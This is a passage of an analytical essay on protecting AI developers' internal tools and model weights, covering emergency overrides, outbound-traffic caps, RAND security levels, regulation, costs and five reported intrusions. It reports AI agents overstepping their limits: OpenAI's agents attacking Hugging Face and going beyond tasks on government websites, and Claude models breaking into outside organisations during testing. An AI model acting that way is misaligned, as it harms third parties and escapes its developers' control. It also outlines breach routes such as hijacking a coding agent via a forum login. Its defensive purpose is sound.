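Cancelling stolen logins quickly also reduces the risk. The 71% figure includes any two thefts in the same year, even if the company cancelled the first login months before the second theft. If the company cancels every stolen login within a week, and thefts occur at random times, the chance that two stolen logins are ever valid at the same time falls to about 10%. Security teams can cancel logins that fast only if they notice thefts quickly, which is one reason to keep good logs.

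All these figures again assume independent thefts. Google's confirmation by phone is a defence against a shared flaw that exposes every laptop at once.

### Emergency override

Any system that controls access may wrongly refuse it. If a faulty update makes the approval service reject everybody, the people who could fix it are locked out too. Companies therefore keep an emergency override that bypasses the normal checks. Engineers call it "breakglass", after fire alarms kept behind glass.

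Barrett and colleagues would generally limit the override to the team responsible for keeping the service running. If the failure affects the network's own access checks, the override should work only from certain rooms with extra physical security. They note the irony of relying on a person's location in a scheme designed not to trust it. The company should watch every use closely, and the teams that may need the override should test it regularly, since it may otherwise fail when they need it.

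Reviewing the override afterwards is difficult because it often gives broad access. If the engineer opened a full command session, the log may show only that she opened it. Recording her commands helps, but a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many recording tools, and even a complete transcript can be hard to follow.

Google usually leaves reviews of overrides to the engineer's own team, because her colleagues know what the job requires and are likely to notice if someone keeps using the override to reach data unrelated to it. The team might go through the past week's overrides at a regular meeting. A central security team looks for outside attackers, because an intruder who moves between teams may leave only one or two odd actions in each.

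The team review can also reveal which routine tools are missing. If engineers used the emergency override three times in a month to restore an old system prompt, the company probably needs a simple tool for that. Each such tool makes overrides rarer and the next unusual one easier to spot. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that takes reviews seriously, approval becomes automatic and engineers start using the override for everyday convenience.

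As a middle course between a narrow tool and full access, the engineer can work through a closely watched intermediary machine. It has no internet connection and reaches only the servers involved in the fault, and a colleague approves each command before it runs. This is slower than an ordinary session, but it lets the engineer improvise.

A later review can discourage abuse and lead to repairs, but it can't bring back copied weights. So it makes much more sense to let the override switch a classifier off or on than to let it export the model. For the same reason, RAND would accept longer outages at its highest security level, where staff would be forbidden to connect an outside device to the isolated network that holds the weights, even to fix a critical fault.

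### Slowing the theft of weights

A cap on outgoing traffic can slow the copying of model weights even if an attacker gets past the login, the approver and the tool, and an attempt to exceed the cap is easy to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic announced what it called preliminary limits of this kind for the systems that hold its weights. It singled them out from more than 100 other security controls as the one more specific to protecting weights.

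Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would still find it very difficult to remove the weights before somebody noticed. It says the work has already helped because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. It also sees the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

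The cap is useful only for large files, as these illustrative sizes show.

| What the attacker copies | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | 32 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| Long system prompt | 50 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| Collection of internal documents | 1 gigabyte | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |
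| Weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |

A cap on data transfers that delays the theft of the weights for more than a week does not protect the key that might give access to them, or stop a person from carrying the weights out on a disk.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views have some support. At 50 tokens a second per reply and four bytes per token, 10 megabits a second is enough for roughly 6,000 simultaneous text replies. But a popular service needs far more, especially if it produces images or video, and the company itself must sometimes move the weights between data centres.

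The cap also has to cover the whole system. If 100 machines can each send 10 megabits a second, an attacker who controls all of them can send 1 gigabit a second and steal a terabyte in 2.2 hours. An attacker who tries to hide in normal traffic by using 1% of a single machine's 10-megabit allowance would need about two and a half years, and by then the model would probably be out of date. Between these extremes, the limit gives defenders time, which helps only if somebody is watching the traffic and has the authority to cut it off.

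### Every control has an administrator

The main objection to this approach is that somebody has to run the controls, just as somebody runs the policy engine in a zero trust network. An administrator, or anyone who steals her access, may be able to approve their own requests or lift the cap on outgoing traffic.

In their example of how to classify access, Google's engineers separate reading and writing data from "infrastructure access", the ability to bypass normal controls. This includes reducing the amount of logging, changing encryption requirements and logging in directly to a machine. They rate infrastructure access as high risk even on systems whose data everyone in the company may read, because the ability to bypass controls is itself dangerous.

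Supporters reply that a company can divide these powers so that nobody holds enough of them to cause harm alone. For example, one system can sign the settings file after a review, while another delivers it to the servers, which accept only signed files. An attacker then needs both a signature and a way to deliver the file to install a malicious one. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding a separately built rate limiter that must issue a token for each server before that server's settings can change, so that a fault or theft in the delivery system can't change every server at once.

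The same method works for the other controls. The people who can raise the traffic cap should have no access to the machines that hold the weights, and the logs should go to a store that the administrators of those machines can't alter. Anthropic applies part of this idea to the code behind its security systems by requiring extra reviews for some changes, a cryptographic signature on each change and a named team to look after critical parts.

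When two teams each guard half of a process, a single theft can still defeat both if their systems accept the same login or run on machines with the same administrator. Google's engineers considered giving staff a second, more secure computer for sensitive work, but in their experience this was expensive, and companies stopped maintaining the extra machines once managers lost interest. The locked-down phone was the cheaper alternative. At its higher security levels, RAND wants the most critical protections built into hardware because it no longer trusts software to provide them. A small company may not have enough qualified people to divide the work at all.

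The most careful arrangements can therefore cover only a few secrets. Rohatgi, in a lecture for a Stanford computer security course, describes keys that a company stores offline, in secure hardware inside safes at several locations. Several people must act together to use them. A large system has huge numbers of other keys, which can leak through software faults, logs and break-ins, and Rohatgi thinks it is probably impossible to secure them all.

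## The case for matching protection to the attacker, and what protection costs

People who hold the third position think the other two are too general. An amateur with a thousand dollars and a free week won't get far into a well-run data centre, while a major intelligence service may get almost anywhere. A developer should therefore first decide which attackers it has to withstand, then assume they will obtain any tool within their means, and build the system so that they still can't cause the worst harms. It should plan for stronger attackers as its models become more dangerous.

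A company whose model only writes product descriptions might protect its on-call console only against a lone criminal with a stolen password, by giving its engineers physical security keys. If its next model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would also have to plan for criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and remove the export function. It might still decide not to protect the log viewer against a foreign state, because reading conversations doesn't give an attacker a copy of the model.

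### How RAND grades attackers

This approach only works if a developer can estimate what each kind of attacker can do. For its 2024 report on model weights, RAND asked 32 experts about this, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It divided attackers into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access. It also listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site, and found real cases of the vast majority of them.

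The experts then judged how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. For example, if bribing an employee scored 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 3 for criminal groups, defences against bribery would begin at the third level. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for states, so a company that plans only for criminals can ignore them.

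The scores are less precise than they look. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND used what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Many of the national security experts also said that most of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, so published cases probably understate what states can do.

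Each score also describes a single operation against an average technology company with basic security, so a company that faces many operations runs a higher overall risk than the score suggests.

### What each level adds

RAND's five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives the effort RAND assumes for one operation, and some of the measures that relate to insiders and privileged access.

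| Level | Attacker | Assumed effort | Measures for insiders and privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access to sensitive systems only for relevant groups of staff; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Lone professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers; physical security keys; logs that nobody can edit |
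| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; hardware protection for logs; occasional integrity tests of employees |
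| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Supervision of everyone who enters; no way to recover a lost key; an isolated network |

The most important change for leaked developer tools comes between SL2 and SL3. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company can therefore meet SL2 without considering what a dishonest administrator could do. At SL3, RAND tells developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. An attacker may work for the company, know of an unreported flaw, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. At this level, matching protection to the attacker therefore means assuming a leak.

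RAND puts dishonest employees in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. The defences also overlap, since a syndicate that has taken over an employee's laptop can pass for that employee.

SL3 puts strict limits on what tools may do with the weights. Even a function that returns one weight at a time would let a user copy them all by calling it repeatedly. At a million weights a second, copying a trillion-weight model would take less than twelve days. RAND also warns against letting researchers run the model with any measure of error they choose, because an engineer could use the results to work out the weights.

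Researchers can still fine-tune a model under these rules. RAND suggests a program with two functions. One accepts inputs and returns the results of the model's last layer, and the other passes corrections back through the model. A researcher can use them to train the model without reading its weights. A thief with the researcher's login would have the same limits, but could still try to train away the model's refusals.

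At SL4, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and it expects much larger losses of productivity. It also wants the security team to have the authority to refuse compromises other departments ask for. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and RAND thought developers would probably need help from the national security agencies.

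The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Extra layers help much less if a single failure can disable them all. Suppose each layer independently stops an attacker 80% of the time. The chance of getting through is then 4% with two layers, 0.16% with four and about 0.0003% with eight. If there is also a 1% chance that the attacker steals an administrator's account that can switch off every layer, the overall chance rises to about 5% with two layers, 1.2% with four and 1% with eight. Going from four layers to eight therefore adds little protection until the company secures that account or limits what it can switch off.

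RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the leading states. A company that reaches SL2 can therefore be fairly confident of the protection it has, but how much protection SL4 gives is still largely a matter of expert opinion.

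### A separate scale for training methods

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this scheme to training methods and other technical know-how, with the help of 20 experts. They kept the five attacker classes but listed 44 ways of obtaining such knowledge. Six were new, mainly because people can pass on a method by talking about it. These include drawing a researcher out in conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder.

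Spying inside the building is another of the six. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. A recorder could easily capture someone explaining a training method, though it couldn't carry away terabytes of weights. According to the court filing, the engineer also used an AI tool for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned that internal AI tools might show employees information they had no permission to see.

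The scale for know-how adds to the one for weights. At its second level, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments, temporary administrative access and software that looks for unusual staff behaviour. At the fourth, the operating system itself separates the compartments, so even an administrator of one can't open files in another. Two people must be present for the most sensitive work, and AI coding assistants must run on the company's own machines. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, remote work ends, and some employees might have to live on site.

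Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first two levels place little burden on staff, the third noticeably restricts daily work, and the last two would probably change how the whole organisation operates. Isolated rooms and security-cleared staff are also slow to arrange, so a company that might need them should start planning years ahead.

The experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned expensive physical protections, such as soundproofed rooms, while those from intelligence services mostly thought them essential against states. Both groups generally accepted that the strictest measures were costly and that determined states were hard to stop without them, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the cost.

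A developer can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. The same reasoning could apply to individual developer tools, although neither RAND report provides a scale for them.

### Which attackers the companies name

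The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out requirements in a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), contained an ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard required protection against criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that used broad, untargeted methods. It did not require protection against states that singled out Anthropic for attack.

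Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 differ in which insiders they cover. SL3 is meant to stop insiders in general, and RAND's example is a senior member of the research team. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its policy to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

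Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision, but it meant the standard no longer required protection against some of the people best placed to misuse developer tools. It came in the same month that the company put ASL-3 into effect with Claude Opus 4. A company that sets its own standard can make it easier to meet by choosing a weaker attacker. In Anthropic's favour, it published the change, so outsiders could see which attackers its claim no longer covered.

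Anthropic has since reorganised the policy. Anthropic (2026) called it a voluntary framework when announcing a third version in February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review. The ASLs, which structured the earlier policy, are now covered only in an appendix of notes.

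Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. It made these recommendations to the whole industry because one company's precautions achieve much less if a competitor leaves an equally capable model exposed.

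OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. That covers nearly every kind of attacker but leaves open how determined an attack the company expects to withstand. A nation-state, for example, might send thousands of employees the same deceptive email, or spend years placing an agent on the research team.

OpenAI grades some of its internal controls by the strength of the model. In August 2026, it required a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a newer model that might reach OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. Unlike RAND's levels, which are based on who might steal a model, these rules mainly concern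 what the model might do.

### What the law asks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The wording applies to dishonest employees as well as hackers, and to tampering as well as theft. But the law doesn't specify how capable an attacker the defences must withstand, so a company could comply with defences that would stop only amateurs, if it described them accurately and met the law's other requirements.

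The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to the graded position. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, taking into account their models' current and expected abilities. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code also calls for background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, reviews of software with access to them, and limits on how many people can reach the weights through an unprotected interface. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act.

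New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, called for reasonable protection against unauthorised access and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". A critical failure of the controls on who can modify a model could also count as a safety incident, which the company would have to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

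None of these texts has a specific rule for log viewers, system-prompt editors or classifier switches. General duties, such as the EU code's requirements for access management, apply to them only indirectly. If an attacker used the on-call console to train away a model's refusals, that would arguably count as an unauthorised modification of the weights. Switching off the classifier would leave the weights unchanged, even though many more harmful answers might reach the public. A company that based its security on what the texts say about weights could therefore fail to protect some of its most powerful tools.

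### What the protection costs

RAND says cost and effort rise steeply from one level of protection to the next, but it gives no prices. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs could not restart until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Outside experts estimated that computing for the investigation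 of the attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that OpenAI paused training of its newest models again in late September after its agents went beyond their tasks on US government websites.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes it as a 20% increase in computing during development. OpenAI more narrowly estimates the overhead at about 20% of the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it monitors, though this varies widely between jobs. If the company monitored 30% of its inference computing, the overhead would be about 6% of the total. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers.

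Staff time may be a larger burden. A single unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. The person didn't say how many engineers were involved or for how long. If this is right, OpenAI gave up a good deal of other engineering work.

These figures don't show what it normally costs to protect developer tools, because OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own AI agents and was changing systems already in use. Three people told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed internal tools such as its sandboxes, and that employees often modified them without testing the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews. Earlier reviews would also have cost money, but they might have prevented some of the delay.

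Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense, and that speed matters more to them than safety from even the country's most dangerous adversaries. Five people familiar with the matter similarly told Reuters that some OpenAI staff who had raised concerns came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it was one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and that its recent actions showed a security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".

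The pauses count against the strongest form of DePue's claim, since OpenAI did give up speed for security. But it did so after a public incident had drawn the attention of officials, including the White House. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that companies give up speed for security once a failure has made the risk obvious but put off security work while the risk is only predicted. This is a serious problem for the graded position, which requires companies to raise their defences before stronger attackers arrive.

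### When weak attackers become stronger

RAND classifies attackers partly by how much skilled work they can put into an operation. If "several weeks" means five weeks and "several months" means five months, a lone professional has about 25 person-days for an operation, and a ten-person criminal group has about 1,000. AI agents that multiplied a person's output by 40 would let the lone professional do as much work as the group. A company that had stopped at SL2 would then face an attack that RAND designed SL3 to withstand, even if no criminal group had targeted it.

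Hacktron, a security company, says three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to get into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. The size and complexity of the repository may once have discouraged intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

States have advantages that extra AI labour doesn't give an attacker. RAND's fourth class of attacker can intercept communications and operate with legal protection, and an AI agent can't easily place a trusted employee inside a company. AI is therefore likely to narrow the gaps between the lower classes more than the gap between criminals and leading states. Defenders can use AI too. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and in November 2026 it announced that outside researchers would use its models to test its defences.

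The grading also matters less for some common weaknesses. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly set permissions, careless former employees and compromised outside software. Such attacks succeed because of the defender's mistakes, so a company needs to guard against them whatever attacker it expects. Physical security keys and prompt removal of old accounts are cheap enough for any developer. Estimating the attacker's strength is more useful when deciding on expensive measures, such as isolated networks and constant supervision, where an overestimate wastes a lot of money and an underestimate leaves serious gaps in protection.

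Such measures can also take years to build, while a developer may learn what a new model can do only a few months before release. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next, but says that those expecting to need several levels within a few years should start the slowest work early. A developer that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may have to leave it idle while engineers build the protection, as OpenAI did with many of its Astra jobs.

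## How often outsiders reach AI developers' tools

All three positions depend partly on how often outsiders get hold of developer tools. Preparing for a leak is worth a lot of effort if this happens every few months, but if it happens once in twenty years, a company might do better to put most of that effort elsewhere.

Five intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2023 and 2026 give some evidence of how often outsiders reach AI developers' tools. Three were unauthorised. Security researchers carried out the other two and told the company afterwards. The accounts come from companies, researchers and unnamed sources with different reasons to exaggerate or minimise an incident, so it matters who makes each claim.

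### OpenAI's staff forum

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from the posts, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. This account comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The New York Times, as reported by Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*.

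OpenAI told its staff and board about the hack in April 2023, informing staff at a company meeting. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI messaging system hacked*, it did not tell the public or the FBI because the hacker had taken no data about users or partners. It also believed the hacker was one person with no ties to a foreign power. The public learned of the hack about fifteen months later from a newspaper report.

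OpenAI's reason for staying silent makes sense if disclosure is meant to warn people whose data has leaked, but it makes less sense for developer tools, because the leak exposed the company's own technical knowledge. A rule requiring companies to report only stolen personal data would not have covered this case.

OpenAI's separation of the forum from its models may have kept the hacker from reaching the models, or the hacker may have been satisfied with the forum and never tried to go further.

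### Access through a contractor

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, because the model was unusually good at cybersecurity tasks. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that a handful of unauthorized people also gained access, through a system linked to a contractor, and had been using the model since its launch.

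The users belonged to a group on Discord, a chat service. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that they worked out the model's online location using information from a breach at a vendor and their knowledge of how Anthropic writes its web addresses. Anthropic said it found no evidence that they got beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026) cites a Reuters report that they did not use the model for cybersecurity.

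In this case the outsiders could use a model but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still end their access. But a criminal group with the same access might have done serious harm before anyone noticed. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the problem from outside, although it may have known earlier.

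Under Kerckhoffs's rule, Anthropic should have expected outsiders to learn the format of its web addresses. Guessing an address should do no harm, because the server should still require a credential that outsiders don't have.

### Infected software

In May 2026, attackers stole credentials from the devices of two OpenAI employees through TanStack, a collection of free software that programmers build into web applications. technonovaplus' *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Cyberattack* (2026), a post on a small technology blog, explains that the attackers proposed a change to the project from a disguised account, and the project's automatic tools ran their code with the project's privileges, so they didn't need a password from TanStack's developers. The attack also spread to packages for the Python programming language, including some associated with the French AI developer Mistral.

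Physical security keys would probably have stopped the callers who deceived Twitter's staff, but they are much less useful here. They protect only the login, so a malicious program running on a laptop can still steal credentials already stored there. The employees may not have been careless, since programmers routinely install packages like these.

The damage depends on what the credentials gave access to and how quickly OpenAI cancelled them. The attack is a real example of a shared flaw, because one infected package can expose many employees at many companies on the same day.

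### From a help forum to internal code

The security company Hacktron got much further into OpenAI, starting from the public help forum for its products. The forum runs on a discussion platform called Discourse. Hacktron's three researchers took control of the forum by exploiting a flaw in the software that Discourse used to process uploaded images.

Control of the help forum should have given the researchers access to little else, but OpenAI's single sign-on system, which lets people use one login for several services, had a separate weakness. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) reports that the researchers used this weakness and their control of the forum to take over several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

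One of these employees had connected Codex to OpenAI's internal code repository. The researchers told Codex to propose a harmless change there, which proved they had access, and then stopped. They avoided reading sensitive code, according to 李's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI has said that its shared repository does not contain the weights.

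Journalists disagree about when this happened. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, puts the work on 23 and 24 June, while 李 says Hacktron reported it on 25 July. July is almost certainly right, because both writers say the breakthrough came after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which 李 dates to 24 July, and Discourse published its security notice on 28 July.

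The researchers chose to stop. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side about 14 hours after they reported it. CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens and revoked affected tokens and sessions".

Revoking the tokens dealt only with this break-in, while narrowing their permissions limits what the next intruder can do. A help forum has to identify its users, but it doesn't need tokens that give access to their coding agents. If OpenAI had restricted the tokens earlier, Hacktron might have taken over the forum but got no further, which is the aim of designing for leakage.

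The case also supports the other side, because an ordinary update would have kept the researchers out of the forum. The developers of the image software had fixed the flaw about a year before, according to Deutscher, but Discourse had not installed the fix.

AI agents make this kind of route more dangerous because employees connect them to many other systems. 李 notes that a ChatGPT or Codex account may be linked to a company's code, Slack messages, email and shared files. Anyone who controls an agent with access to all of these can use every connection its owner has made, which undermines the separation that a zero trust network is meant to provide.

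The attack also took little time or money. Hacktron had struggled for several sessions to make it work with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus 5 produced a working version within hours. According to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, the attack on OpenAI and Discourse took an AI agent a few days and the researchers a few hours. A wider project, which used the same image software against companies including Slack, Zoom and Meta, took three people two months and cost less than $3,000 in model fees.

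This cost is well within the $10,000 that RAND assumes for a lone professional. Three people working full time for two months put in about 120 person-days, well above the 25 or so that RAND assumes for the lone professional but far below the 1,000 for the criminal group. The researchers were specialists and, according to The Wall Street Journal, used a special version of Claude for qualified security professionals, so an amateur with $3,000 would probably not have got the same result.

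### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, got into some of Anthropic's business systems and reported it in early October 2026. It was testing them under a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders for the flaws they find.

Inc. Russia gives both sides' accounts, drawing on The Washington Post. Cathedral says its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in, through flaws in ordinary business software that Anthropic and many other companies buy. The agents reached meeting transcripts, information about salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

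Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach customers' messages, the models' replies, source code or weights. It adds that the researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to other companies' products.

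These accounts are mostly consistent, but they differ in emphasis and in how they interpret the result. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it followed normal industry practice and kept its access to data to a minimum.

It is less clear what stopped the agents. Anthropic told The Washington Post, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us", and that it cut off their access "the same day". That could mean the day of the first alert, in which case monitoring ended the intrusion, or the day of Cathedral's report, in which case Anthropic acted only after the researchers came forward. The word "some" implies that the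 monitoring missed part of what the agents did. Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in how people see the case. Cathedral sells security work, has contracts with three federal agencies and has raised $160 million from investors, so it benefits from an alarming result. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced on 2 November that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defences. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make the breach sound small.

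Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. An unnamed Trump administration official said that if such a new company could get in, China would probably have little difficulty. This worry is reasonable, but the US government is one of Cathedral's customers. Anthropic also informed federal officials of the incident, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

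The usual arrangements for outside testing can easily miss this route. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems run by a supplier or contractor, even if they have an Anthropic web address, and directs researchers to follow the other company's rules instead. Cathedral worked under a separate paid programme whose terms may differ. The exclusion is understandable, since Anthropic can't authorise attacks on another firm, but real attackers may target the systems that authorised testers have to avoid.

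### What the intruders reached

In at least four of the five cases, outsiders got in through another organisation's systems or software. A developer with excellent controls on its own console can still lose information through a meeting-transcript service or an image library. In Hacktron's case, OpenAI didn't run the faulty image software, but it did decide how much someone could do with a forum login.

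Knowledge and credentials leaked repeatedly. Outsiders read internal discussions at both companies, stole credentials from two employees' devices and took over employees' accounts. In one case they also gained use of a restricted model, and in a later case, a coding agent with access to internal software.

None of the public accounts describes a theft of weights. Weights may be better protected, as they should be if companies follow anything like RAND's advice, but these five cases provide little evidence of how well that protection would stop a capable attacker. Hacktron stopped after proposing one harmless change, Cathedral was looking for flaws to report, and the people who used Mythos apparently wanted to try the model. None of them is known to have spent months trying to copy a model.

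The cases therefore give developers good reason to assume that internal discussions and widely held credentials will leak, but much less reason to assume that weights will. None of the cases is a successful attack on an on-call console that can switch off safeguards, although an employee's coding agent comes fairly close to such a console because it can propose changes to the software.

### Why a count of cases is not a rate

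The simplest way to estimate how often such intrusions happen would be to count them and divide by the number of years. This fails because an intrusion becomes public only if someone notices it and someone then makes it known. If there are N intrusions, people notice a share d of them, and a share q of those become public, then the expected number of public cases is

N × d × q.

Three of the five cases were unauthorised. The table shows how many intrusions there would have been in total under different assumptions, none of which comes from a survey.

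| Share noticed (d) | Share of those made public (q) | Intrusions behind three public cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 12 |
| 20% | 25% | 60 |
| 10% | 20% | 150 |

The same three cases are thus compatible with 4 intrusions or with 150.

There is reason to doubt the top row. The main part of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began on 8 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

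That disclosure led Anthropic to review records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three told Anthropic they hadn't noticed. Three organisations are far too few to give a general figure, and they may have had weaker security than an AI developer. Still, nobody would have counted these intrusions if Anthropic had not looked for them.

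Hacktron similarly said it knew of only one company, Shopify, that had detected its activity, even though Hacktron had sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them. Other companies may have noticed without telling Hacktron. But a thief who only copies a file should be harder to notice than someone who keeps crashing software.

Accidental exposures are also difficult to count. If an employee publishes a key by mistake and deletes it a week later, the company may be unable to tell whether anyone copied it. One company might record this as a leak and another as a near miss.

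People hear about researchers' successful break-ins but rarely about their failed attempts, so news reports can overstate how often attempts succeed. Suppose 100 teams each have an independent 3% chance of breaking into a given developer in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, so newspapers would report a break-in almost every year even though about 97 of every 100 attempts failed. The developer may care more about the 95% chance of any break-in than about each team's 3% chance, because one success is enough to cause harm. But this holds only if real attackers are as numerous and skilled as the researchers.

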